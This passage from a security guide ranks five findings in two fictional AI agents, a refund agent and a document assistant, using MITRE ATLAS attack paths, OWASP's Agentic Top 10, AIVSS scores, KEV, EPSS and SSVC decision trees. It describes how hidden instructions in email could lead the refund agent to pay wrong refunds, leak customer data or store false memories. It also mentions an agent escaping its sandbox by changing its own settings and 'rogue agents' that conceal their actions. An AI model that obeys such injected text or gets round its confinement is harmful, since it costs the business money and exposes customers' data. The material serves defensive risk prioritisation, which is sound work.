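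However, a technique that recurs is not always a choke point, which is a step where blocking the attacker should stop the attack. MITRE's summary of the one-click attack mentions no prompt injection. The attacker went from the link to the settings and then to the computer, so even a perfect defence against injection would have left that path open. A better test than counting how often a technique appears is to remove it from the graph and see which paths still reach the attacker's goal.

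The evidence is also limited. The four cases cover ten days and one product, and all came from researchers, who have reason to publish what is new. They are a good guide to what an OpenClaw user should look at first, but a weaker guide for an organisation where nobody can install add-ons for the agent.

Finding a choke point doesn't guarantee a way to block it. MITRE suggested countering prompt injection with guardrails (filters on what goes into and out of the model) and by restricting tool use when the agent is handling untrusted data, but it listed mitigations for changes to the agent's configuration as "Still Under Investigation".

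OpenClaw's developers use ATLAS. The project's community maintains a draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers the agent, its messaging channels and its marketplace for skills, and invites readers to propose attack chains. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) supports this use. The consultancy has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. It rates ATLAS "Assess", which means the catalogue is worth exploring but not that teams should adopt it.

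### Paths through the refund agent

A team can draw paths for its own agent in the same way, on paper or with a tool such as Attack Flow. MITRE's *Blog Posts* describes Attack Flow as turning incident evidence into connected flows.

Finding C maps to AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection. Finding D maps to AML.T0080.000, the memory form of AI Agent Context Poisoning. The ATLAS entry for memory poisoning connects the two techniques, because MITRE gives indirect prompt injection as one way to plant a false memory.

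An attacker who sends an email with hidden text could cause at least four kinds of harm. The agent could pay a wrong refund. It could look up another customer's order and put the details in its reply. It could store a false rule that makes it keep paying wrong refunds in later conversations, or one that makes it refuse refunds to genuine customers. The table shows which techniques the attacker needs for each.

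| ATLAS technique | One wrong refund | Customer data sent out | Repeated wrong refunds | Genuine customers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent tool invocation (AML.T0053) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data from AI services, through agent tools (AML.T0085.001) | No | Yes | No | No |
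| Exfiltration via agent tool invocation (AML.T0086) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Financial harm (AML.T0048.000) | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All four paths use indirect prompt injection, which makes finding C the choke point. Three of them also use tool invocation. The last does not, because the agent harms genuine customers by *not* calling the payment system, so restricting payments would not help them.

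If the shop could block indirect prompt injection completely, it could put D off for months, since attackers could no longer reach the memory through email. But Cheah's argument that a complete fix is unlikely applies here, and a partial fix works much better on some paths than on others.

In the shop's tests, 15% of malicious emails succeeded. Suppose a filter reduces that to 5%. The expected loss from one-off wrong refunds falls by two-thirds, because each loss needs its own successful email. A false memory needs only one success. If the same rates apply to planting memories, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has this chance of succeeding at least once:

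- before the filter: 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%
- after the filter: 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The filter breaks the link between C and D much less well than the two-thirds figure suggests, so D needs its own fix.

The £50 cap that the owner chose under the governance approach applies at the tool invocation step. It limits both paths that lead to lost money, however often the model follows the attacker's instructions. Drawing the paths shows the owner that the cap suits the £2,000 tolerance but leaves two of the four harms untouched. One of them is the disclosure of customers' details in a reply, which the owner had said the organisation would not tolerate at all.

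### The OWASP Agentic Top 10

Many teams will come across the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list, before they come across ATLAS. OWASP published it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers, according to OWASP (2025). The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, illustrates some of the risks with known incidents.

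| Number | Risk | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | None |
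| ASI08 | Cascading failures | None |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of people's trust in agents | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | Replit |

ATLAS catalogues techniques that attackers use, while the OWASP list of risks also includes things that can go wrong without an attacker. Two examples are cascading failures, in which a false signal spreads through automated systems, and rogue agents, which conceal what they are doing or act on their own initiative. A team that used only ATLAS could overlook both.

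The list is weaker at showing order. Finding C belongs under ASI01, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decisions. Finding D belongs under ASI06, but the numbering does not show that an attacker can get from C to D. The numbers are also the same for every organisation, so they cannot replace a ranking. OWASP describes the list as "a clear starting point".

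Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the ten risks are not theoretical. Their post names an incident for six of them, so the evidence it offers for the other four is weaker. A team with one agent can reasonably set aside ASI07, which concerns messages between agents.

### What a taxonomy cannot supply

Neither ATLAS nor the OWASP list includes the value of a particular target. The document assistant also reads text that somebody else wrote, so it too could be open to indirect prompt injection. That finding would have the same identifier and maturity level as C, even though only the refund agent can pay out money. ATLAS has a category for financial harm but attaches no amount to it, so the organisation has to supply the amount, as it did with the £2,000 tolerance.

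A taxonomy also includes no deadlines for fixes. In the maturity field, Realized means that an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. It doesn't measure urgency, because the incident could have happened years ago, against a system quite unlike the shop's.

The most serious objection is that a team can count only the paths it has thought of, and attackers who find one blocked will look for another. The shop might protect its mailbox and then discover that the agent also reads the delivery notes customers type into the order form. Supporters can fairly reply that a detour slows the attacker down, and that someone who ranks findings one at a time has no map that would show the detour. Still, the count of broken paths is a minimum estimate of what an attacker can do, and the team should redraw the map whenever the agent gets a new tool or a new source of text.

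### The order for the five findings

Findings A and B each add a path through the document assistant, which makes six in all.

| Order | Finding | Paths it lies on | Why it goes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C: the refund agent follows instructions hidden in email | 4 | Every known path through the refund agent starts here |
| 2 | D: an attacker can plant false entries in the refund agent's memory | 2 | One successful email is enough, so a partial fix for C leaves D exposed |
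| 3 | B: attackers can read files through the document assistant's connector | 1 | The path leads straight to the files |
| 4 | A: attackers can run code through a library in the document assistant | 1 | The attacker must also escape the sandbox to do much harm |
| 5 | E: nothing logs the refund agent's tool calls | 0 | No attacker needs this weakness to succeed |

C and D come first, as they did under governance, but for different reasons. The main change is that E drops from third to last. Missing logs are not a step in any attack, so adding them scores nothing under a method that counts the attack paths each fix breaks. This is a flaw in the method. MITRE's OpenClaw report lists logging among the mitigations for memory poisoning, and a sensible team would add the logs while fixing D.

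The order of D and B is debatable because B is the only finding that attackers are already using, which a count of paths doesn't reflect. In the one-click attack on OpenClaw, the attacker escaped the sandbox by changing the agent's own settings, which is another reason to test the sandbox around A. If code running inside the document assistant can change the settings that confine it, A should move above B.

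## Score each finding: CVSS adjusted for agents

A map of attack paths shows where each finding leads, but it takes time to draw and doesn't give managers a number they can compare with last month's. Most security teams already have one for conventional software, the CVSS base score. But when applied to agents, the score leaves out what the flawed software can do, as findings A and C showed.

OWASP designed AIVSS to correct this while keeping CVSS as the starting point. It released the current version, v0.8, on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP prepared this version after receiving more than 1,000 public comments on the previous one. It has not released version 1.0.

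### Why an agent can make a flaw worse

OWASP argues that in ordinary software, the application's permissions set a fixed limit on the harm a flaw can do. The same flaw can do more damage in an agent, because an agent can plan a series of steps, use several tools and remember what it learns. OWASP calls these capabilities a "force multiplier".

OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a base score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP considers the same flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

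*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) gives a good reason to adjust CVSS for agents. It studies skills, the add-ons that extend what an agent can do, and notes that CVSS works from a component's fixed characteristics. CVSS therefore misses how easily instructions can hijack a skill and how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others. For example, a skill that reads files is more dangerous alongside one that sends data out. However, the paper doesn't show that OWASP's adjustment is the right one.

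### The ten factors

The analyst first scores the flaw with CVSS version 4.0. OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores because the two versions measure impact differently. OWASP also tells analysts to count harm to every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools or through other agents. For the refund agent, the payment system therefore counts as a subsequent system, which settles the earlier uncertainty.

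The analyst then gives each of ten factors a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shortens OWASP's descriptions and adds the values assumed for the two fictional agents.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Refund agent | Document assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Broad tools with high authority | 1 | 0 |
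| Language | The agent takes only structured inputs | Natural language directly drives planning and tool use | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely and guardrails are weak | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Logs make every action traceable | Nobody can trace why the agent acted | 1 | 0.5 |
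| Persistence | The agent has no memory | Memory lasts from one session to the next | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity | The agent has one fixed account | The agent can take on different roles as it runs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | The agent works alone | Many agents coordinate in complex ways | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | The configuration never changes | The agent can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0.5 | 0 |
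| **Total** | | | **8.0** | **3.0** |

A limited version of a capability, such as memory that lasts for a single session, scores half a point. The refund agent gets half a point for self-modification because its stored notes later become part of its input. It also gets half a point for identity, assuming it uses separate credentials for email and payments.

### The formula, and how 2.1 becomes 7.1

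Dividing the factor total by 10 gives *f*, which is 0.8 for the refund agent and 0.3 for the document assistant. The formula needs two more inputs:

- The threat multiplier, *t*, is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
- The mitigation factor, *M*, is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated and can enforce. The default is 1.00.

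With *B* as the CVSS base score, the formula is:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *f* × *t*) × *M*

The term 10 − *B* is the gap between the base score and the maximum. The agent's capabilities determine how much of that gap is added to the base score, so the result can't exceed 10.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift the goal of a long-running online assistant a little at a time. The assistant starts giving inaccurate answers, and monitoring doesn't detect the change. The CVSS base score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult, needs active user interaction and does little damage. The calculation has four steps:

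1. The gap is 10 − 2.1 = 7.9.
2. Language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification score 1 each, autonomy scores 0.5, and the other three score 0. The total is 6.5, so *f* is 0.65.
3. With *t* at 0.97, the increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
4. With *M* at 1, the result is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1.

The finding moves from Low to High, the largest increase in OWASP's ten examples. OWASP treats a large increase as a sign that the agent's deployment is the main source of risk. It recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on a patch.

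This is an odd example to support the theory, because the assistant has no tools and the attack only makes its answers less accurate. Nothing multiplies the harm the way emailing a database to a competitor would. The increase is large because a low base score leaves a large gap to fill. The example also depends on a generous reading of the factor table. OWASP gives self-modification a full point because the agent updates its own goal, but an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration should get half a point. That would lower the result to 6.7, which is Medium.

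### Scores for the five findings

These scores use the factor totals above and set *M* to 1 throughout.

| Finding | CVSS base | *f* | *t* | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attackers can run code through a library in the document assistant | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 9.5 | Critical |
| C: the refund agent follows instructions hidden in email | 6.9 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 9.3 | Critical |
| D: an attacker can plant false entries in the refund agent's memory | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 9.1 | Critical |
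| B: attackers can read files through the document assistant's connector | 7.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 8.0 | High |
| E: nothing logs the refund agent's tool calls | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 7.2 | High |

C and D overtake B because the refund agent can do far more than the document assistant. AIVSS is meant to make this correction. The 30-day deadline for high and critical findings, which did not apply to C under CVSS, now applies to all five findings.

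Finding A stays first, although it ranked last on governance and fourth on the attack map. With *M* = 1, the sandbox does not lower its score. If the organisation tests the sandbox and finds that it holds, *M* can fall to 0.67, which lowers A's score to 6.4 and moves it to last place. OWASP's default is sensible here, since an untested sandbox is a poor reason to delay fixing a flaw with a base score of 9.3.

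Finding E's rank depends on the threat multiplier. E gets 0.50 because there is no known exploit, but it is hard to say what an exploit for missing logs would look like. OWASP uses 0.97 in all ten of its examples, including one about missing logs with the same base score of 5.3. At 0.97, E would score 8.9 and rank above B.

### Three consequences of the formula

The three consequences below are an independent analysis of the formula, not claims that OWASP makes. With *M* at 1, the formula rearranges to:

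AIVSS = 10*ft* + (1 − *ft*) × *B*

Every finding therefore starts from a fixed number, set by the agent and the threat, and adds a fraction of its CVSS score.

Findings with the same *f*, *t* and *M* stay in CVSS order, unless *f* and *t* are both 1, in which case they all score 10. AIVSS can help a team choose between agents, but if the team applies one factor total to twenty demonstrated flaws in a single agent, those flaws will still be in CVSS order.

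The formula also gives high scores to minor flaws in a capable agent. For a demonstrated, unmitigated flaw in the refund agent, it becomes 7.76 + 0.224*B*, where *B* is the base score, so the result can't fall below 7.76. A base score of 5.4 is enough for a Critical rating. A flaw with a base score of 2.0 would get 8.2 and rank above finding B, which attackers are already using.

Active exploitation makes very little difference to the score. Moving from a demonstrated exploit to real attacks raises *t* by 0.03, which adds at most 0.3. If fraudsters started sending hidden instructions to the refund agent, C would rise from 9.3 to 9.4. The attacks already under way against B add less than 0.03 to its score before rounding.

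OWASP's own examples cluster towards the top of the scale.

| Band | Examples by CVSS base score | Examples by AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

AIVSS barely changes the order of the examples, even though their factor totals range from 6.5 to 9.5 and OWASP says that the method can "significantly reshuffle the rank order of findings". It separates two examples that had tied at 9.4 and swaps only one other pair, as cascading failures rise from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtake identity impersonation, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Larger reordering requires agents that differ as much as the refund agent and the document assistant do.

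The example scores are also a poor guide to which kinds of risk matter most. In a December 2025 survey, OWASP's contributors placed goal manipulation among the three most severe of the ten categories. Its example has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten, probably because it describes a mild case.

### OWASP's answers

OWASP's guidance partly addresses each consequence. For the unchanged order, its answer is that analysts should score the factors separately for each vulnerability. In the example about missing logs, language and context score 0 because the failure is a defect in the code. Applying the same reasoning to finding E lowers *f* to 0.6 and the score from 7.2 to 6.7, which is Medium.

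Scoring this way can change the order of findings within one agent. If an analyst decides that long-term memory plays no part in C, *f* drops to 0.7 and C scores 9.0, just below D's 9.1. But the analyst must make ten judgements for every finding. The factor descriptions don't help much, because most of them cover what the agent can do, not which of its capabilities matter to a particular flaw. OWASP's example of identity impersonation adds to the confusion. An attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and the factors describe the attacker's agent, which the victim can't limit.

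On crowding at the top of the scale, OWASP advises analysts to ignore decimals within a band and treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. This is sound advice for a score built from rough judgements. But A, C and D then tie, as do B and E, so the team needs another way to order each group. (OWASP is also developing a decision tree to use alongside the bands.)

Ignoring decimals makes the boundaries between bands matter more. D is Critical with an unrounded score of 9.06, but an analyst could reasonably give the refund agent only half a point for tools because its payment tool does one narrow job. D would then score 8.9 and drop to High.

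On active exploitation, OWASP replies that a demonstrated attack on an agent is very close to a real one. Attackers can often write the exploit in plain language and use AI agents to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. This is persuasive for C, since anyone who reads about the hidden email text can copy it. But OWASP gives no figures to support the claim, and a team with time for only one fix this week would still want to know that attackers are using B today.

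The guidance also leaves some double counting. Analysts include the systems an agent can reach in the CVSS score, then count that reach again under tools. In finding E, the missing logs are both the flaw itself and the reason opacity scores 1. This second overlap is useful because it means AIVSS scores reflect some of the benefit of logging that counting attack paths missed. Adding logs could cut opacity to 0.5, which would lower *f* to 0.75 for the refund agent's other findings and reduce D's score from 9.1 to 8.9.

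### How much credit a fix receives

The £50 cap on automatic refunds cuts the average loss from each malicious email from £60 to £7.50. An analyst might account for this by lowering the autonomy and tools factors by half a point each. C would then fall from 9.3 to 9.0 and stay Critical. If the analyst instead leaves the factors unchanged and counts the cap as a partial mitigation, C scores 7.7.

Neither result reflects the size of the improvement, because none of the ten factors measures how much the organisation could lose. An agent that can refund up to £50 could score the same on all ten factors as one that can refund up to £50,000.

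Even strong, validated defences reduce a score by only a third, because the lowest mitigation factor is 0.67. A finding with these defences can't score above 6.7, so it is never rated High or Critical. OWASP explains that no defence can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour, and describes the 0.67 limit as provisional until organisations report data on how well mitigations work.

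### The 2025 version gave a different order

OWASP's 2025 version averaged the CVSS base score and the factor total, then applied the threat multiplier. This gave the flaw and the agent equal weight and let a limited agent lower a score.

With the same factor totals and the older value of 0.91 for a flaw with no known exploit, the five findings would score 7.2 (C), 6.7 (D), 6.1 (E), 6.0 (A) and 5.1 (B). These figures are approximate because the list of factors was slightly different. All three of the refund agent's findings come first, as they did under governance. Version 0.8 prevents an agent's limits from lowering a technical score unless the analyst credits them as mitigations, and that change puts A back at the top.

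In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) applied the averaging formula to 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced so that shopping agents can pay on a user's behalf. They scored each threat separately for every type of deployment it applied to, and only eight reached High in any of them. They then built working attacks that covered all eight.

Averaging can lower a severe score considerably. For example, a demonstrated flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9, in an agent whose factors total 4, would score 6.3. Under version 0.8, it could not score below 8.9 without credit for mitigations. A scale that puts 40 of 48 threats below High helps a team prioritise more than one that puts almost everything at the top, but this doesn't show that the other eight were the right ones to rate High or above. Aviv and colleagues also asked eight raters to score threats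 to check whether experts would arrive at the same bands.

### Keeping the scores current

Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, doubts that most organisations can use AIVSS in its present form. Westcott heads threat research at Spektion, which has a commercial interest in an alternative because it sells software that monitors how programs behave. The practical objections still deserve attention. Analysts need to understand the agent in detail and have expertise in AI security, and OWASP asks them to reassess a system whenever a change may affect its risk.

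Westcott counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's coding tool Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If we assume for the sake of argument that three per cent of them changed the risk, a customer would have had to rescore the same vulnerability at least 15 times. The refund agent would probably need rescoring less often, since most changes to it come from the shop or its model supplier.

Westcott expects that only an AI product's developers will know enough to score it, but the organisation that deploys the product decides what it can reach and who approves its actions. To score an agent it has bought, a company would need the vendor to disclose a good deal about how the agent works.

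Contrary to what Westcott says, AIVSS can score findings that have no published CVE, such as C, D and E. OWASP requires a CVSS version 4.0 score, but an organisation's own analysts can produce one, as OWASP did for its ten example scenarios.

### Scores based on measured attacks

The AIVSS factors are all judgements. Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, proposes a score based on measured attacks. CIA stands for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The additions are trust, meaning justified confidence in what an AI system claims, and autonomy, meaning that people keep their own independent judgement. (In AIVSS, autonomy refers to the agent's freedom to act.)

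Aydin ran 12,180 trials on seven AI architectures, covering seven kinds of failure, such as accepting false claims planted in source material. Aydin scores each kind by multiplying the proportion of attacks that succeed, their impact, and a modifier for differences between architectures, then rescales the results so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10.

Aydin calculates the risk that remains after a defence by reducing the score in proportion to the fall in successful attacks. If a filter cuts successful attacks on the refund agent from 15% to 5%, the remaining risk is a third of the original. Under AIVSS, it would be at least two-thirds, however well the filter worked.

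Aydin's method can also show when a defence increases risk. Prompts that told models to verify information often made them more likely to accept planted errors, and the risk score for that kind of attack rose from 5.2 to 6.9. In the worst case, the error rate rose by 135%. AIVSS can't show a defence increasing risk, because *M* never exceeds 1.

The CIA+TA scores also have serious weaknesses. Aydin set impact to 1 for all seven kinds of failure, so the published scores mostly reflect how often attacks worked. Rescaling also makes each score depend on the others. Identity confusion, in which a model adopts a persona that overrides its limits, scores 0 even though about 22% of attacks succeeded, and adding an eighth kind of failure could change every score. The trials measured the quality of models' answers, not outcomes such as wrongly paid refunds. The most useful part for an organisation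 is testing its own agent before and after adding a defence, which it can do without adopting the 0-to-10 scale.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a score for agents that reflects what a particular organisation could lose, which neither AIVSS nor Aydin's published scores do. The owner of the business line rates the potential harm from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. An agent that only retrieves information rates 1, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation rates 10. The score also accounts for the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 to 5, and the number of tools it has at each level of severity. It would clearly separate the refund agent from the document assistant, but C, D and E would all get the same score because it rates the whole agent.

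## Follow the evidence of exploitation: catalogues, forecasts and decision trees

When attackers start using a flaw, its AIVSS score rises by at most 0.3. Many practitioners would give exploitation far more weight. They would first fix the flaws attackers are already using, then those attackers are likely to use next, and only then consider severity.

### Why evidence of attack should come first

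Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reported evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month. There are now more than 318,000 published CVEs, so attackers use roughly 4% of them in any month, though the two figures are 15 months apart. A team that fixed everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more would have to fix over half of all published vulnerabilities, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Empirical Security maintains the EPSS model and sells support for it, so it has an interest in this argument. Even so, a rule that selects half of all flaws is a poor way to find the roughly 4% that attackers use in a given month.

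A severe flaw may also go unused for years. The SANS Internet Storm Center argues that a dormant 9.8-rated flaw in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5-rated one that ransomware groups are using as one step in their attacks.

Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS* reports that the security team at Anthropic, an AI company, recommends patching everything in KEV first, then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold. O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* says this advice makes public what was already a private consensus. By its account, in 2019 a working security chief might have stopped treating every CVSS score of 9.8 as an emergency but kept CVSS in the report.

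Supporters also want the method's output to be an action. A developer can't tell from a score of 8.0 whether to drop other work, but can from an instruction to fix the flaw within 14 days.

### How a flaw enters KEV

CISA adds a flaw to KEV if the flaw has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and defenders have a clear action to take, such as installing an update. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts failed attacks as evidence, along with attacks on honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for the flaw, researching it or publishing exploit code does not count. Finding B could therefore enter KEV, but finding A could not, because it has public exploit code but no reported attacks.

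CISA updates the catalogue within 24 hours of receiving evidence, according to SecurityWeek. Some evidence comes from security vendors, researchers and partners, and CISA's analysts also search public sources every day.

The catalogue is growing faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November 2026, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025. Four-fifths of the increase came after July. Most of the newly listed flaws are recent, since 231 of the 324 have CVE numbers from 2026.

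KEV is still a short list. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, which combines the catalogue with some other exploited flaws, had 1,825 entries at the end of November. Jacobs found more than six times as many flaws exploited in a single month. A flaw's listing in KEV is therefore strong evidence that it has been attacked, but its absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

### The deadlines that follow

US federal agencies must fix the flaws in KEV by set deadlines. CISA's 2021 directive, *BOD 22-01*, set the original rules and established the catalogue. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04 to harmonise and improve those rules and an older set for internet-facing systems. Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines by 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that certifies cloud services.

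Under the new directive, an agency answers four questions about each flaw. Is it in KEV? Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them? Would they gain partial or total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers. (CERT/CC is the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.)

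| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Deadline if control is partial | Deadline if control is total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
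| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

Every flaw in KEV has a deadline of 14 days or less, but CISA doesn't always wait for evidence of attacks. If a flaw outside KEV is exposed, automatable and gives total control, agencies have three days to fix it, which is less time than they have for many flaws in KEV.

The investigation is needed because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's recommended timetable, in which agencies identify the affected systems within 2 hours of the KEV listing, collect evidence before patching, and produce a report within 72 hours. Deadlines can also change with circumstances, so an agency that takes a system off the internet may have longer to fix it.

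The directive binds federal agencies, and contractors only if their contracts require it. CISA encourages other organisations to do something similar. FedRAMP has made compatible rules mandatory for the cloud services it certifies, also from 7 December, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Under those rules, providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the provider has evidence otherwise.

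Missing data makes the table harder to use. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA has published the necessary assessments for only 45.8% of CVEs. For the rest, agencies have to judge automation and technical impact themselves. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells assessments that fill this gap.

The organisation with the five findings could use the same table voluntarily. Suppose only staff can reach the document assistant, and B is in CISA's KEV catalogue and gives partial control. The fix for B would then be due in 14 days. A gives total control but is not in KEV, so its fix would be due in 60 days if attackers could automate the attack, and at the next major upgrade if they could not.

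Finding C has no CVE, so it can't be in KEV, but the team can answer "no" to the KEV question and continue. Anybody can email the refund agent, and a script could send hundreds of malicious emails. If the team counts the agent as exposed, the attack as automatable and the attacker's control as partial, C is due in 14 days. The head of customer service chose the same deadline based on the £2,000 tolerance.

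### What EPSS forecasts

KEV lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, so a team that used only KEV would always act after somebody else had been attacked. EPSS provides a daily forecast of the probability that attackers will exploit each CVE in the next 30 days.

EPSS also gives a percentile, which people can easily confuse with the probability. GitHub (2024) describes a flaw with a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile. The score is the chance of exploitation within 30 days, while the percentile means that 95% of other vulnerabilities are less likely to be exploited. Because attackers leave most flaws alone, a flaw can have a high percentile but a low probability.

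EPSS uses characteristics of the vulnerability and the affected products, along with published exploit code that a separate classifier finds and sorts, according to VulDB's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*. The current version, EPSS v5, dates from 15 June 2026 and scores all published CVEs. Its developers improved the classifier and recalibrated the probabilities to match observed exploitation more closely. If the calibration is good, attackers should exploit about five out of every hundred flaws with a score of 5%. A team could then use the score as the likelihood in a risk calculation, although good calibration doesn't by itself show that EPSS predicts attacks well.

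The team chooses the threshold. O'Reilly suggests basing it on capacity or risk tolerance, so the organisation's preferences still matter. A team with time for 20 fixes a month could lower the threshold until 20 flaws qualified.

EPSS gives every organisation the same probability for the same CVE. Finding A would get the same forecast whether the faulty library ran in a sandboxed assistant or on an open payment server. Empirical Security calls EPSS a "global baseline" and says a team that stops there has taken only the first step.

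### Why SSVC ends in a decision

SSVC combines evidence of exploitation with facts about the organisation. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, its creators, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), object to single scores because "Decisions are not numbers." They accept that a number can sometimes lead straight to a decision, as when parents take a child with a temperature of 40.5°C to hospital.

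CVSS scores are less clear-cut. FIRST designed them to be accurate to within half a point, and the Critical band starts at 9.0. Spring and colleagues calculate that, if the errors follow a bell curve, a flaw scored 8.9 has a 60% chance of being High and a 40% chance of being Critical. An organisation with a different deadline for each band would treat it as High. Their calculation applies to version 3 of CVSS, and FIRST has since changed how it calculates scores, but a small error near a boundary can still change the deadline, as with finding D under AIVSS.

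They also argue that numbers are useful only when the data exist and people agree on how to measure them, and that vulnerability management meets neither condition. They cite research showing that analysts interpret the elements of a CVSS score inconsistently, and expect any system that merely adds metrics to CVSS to have the same problem. This criticism applies to AIVSS, a later system that adds ten factors to a CVSS score.

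Their alternative is a decision tree. For each input, the analyst chooses one of a few described values, and the combination of values determines the action. Different groups can have different trees, because a company that writes a patch faces a different decision from one that installs it. Anyone who disagrees with the result can find the choice that produced it. For example, the head of customer service could more easily challenge a claim that refund fraud would disrupt "a major business function" than a factor total of 8.0.

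However, descriptive categories have boundaries too, and two analysts may disagree about whether an impact is significant or critical. That one answer can change the action the tree recommends, so a tree moves some of the uncertainty from the result to the inputs. Spring and colleagues described their trees as hypotheses that needed testing before anyone considered them fit for use.

### CERT/CC's draft tree for AIVSS

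CERT/CC has drafted an SSVC tree for agents, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*. The draft is on a staging site, where the introduction still read "TODO WRITE ME" in January 2026, so CERT/CC may since have changed the details. It has the same name as OWASP's scoring system but doesn't use the formula or a CVSS score. The analyst provides three inputs:

- **Exploitation** is none, public proof of concept, or active. A well-known method of attack counts as a public proof of concept, even if nobody has published code.
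- **Agentic impact level** is copilot, specialist or prime mover. A copilot is heavily constrained and can't execute code. A specialist has significant autonomy within a defined domain. A prime mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic.
- **Systemic impact** is contained, significant or critical. Contained harm affects only the agent, one user's data or a non-critical system. Significant harm affects a major business function or causes moderate financial loss. Critical harm threatens the whole organisation, public safety or critical infrastructure.

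The four outcomes are defer (take no action for now), scheduled (fix during regular maintenance), out-of-cycle (fix sooner than that) and immediate (drop other work to fix it).

The document assistant is a copilot with contained impact, because it can only read files and the files are not sensitive. The refund agent is a specialist with significant impact. It works in one domain, but it spends money without approval and keeps what it learns. Together, the two agents use six of the draft's 27 combinations.

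| Agent | No known exploitation | Public proof of concept | Active exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document assistant (copilot, contained) | Defer | Scheduled: **A** | Out-of-cycle: **B** |
| Refund agent (specialist, significant) | Scheduled: **E** | Out-of-cycle: **C, D** | Immediate |

C and D have no public exploit code, but hidden instructions and memory poisoning are well-known methods. B, C and D therefore need fixing ahead of the regular schedule, while A and E can wait for it.

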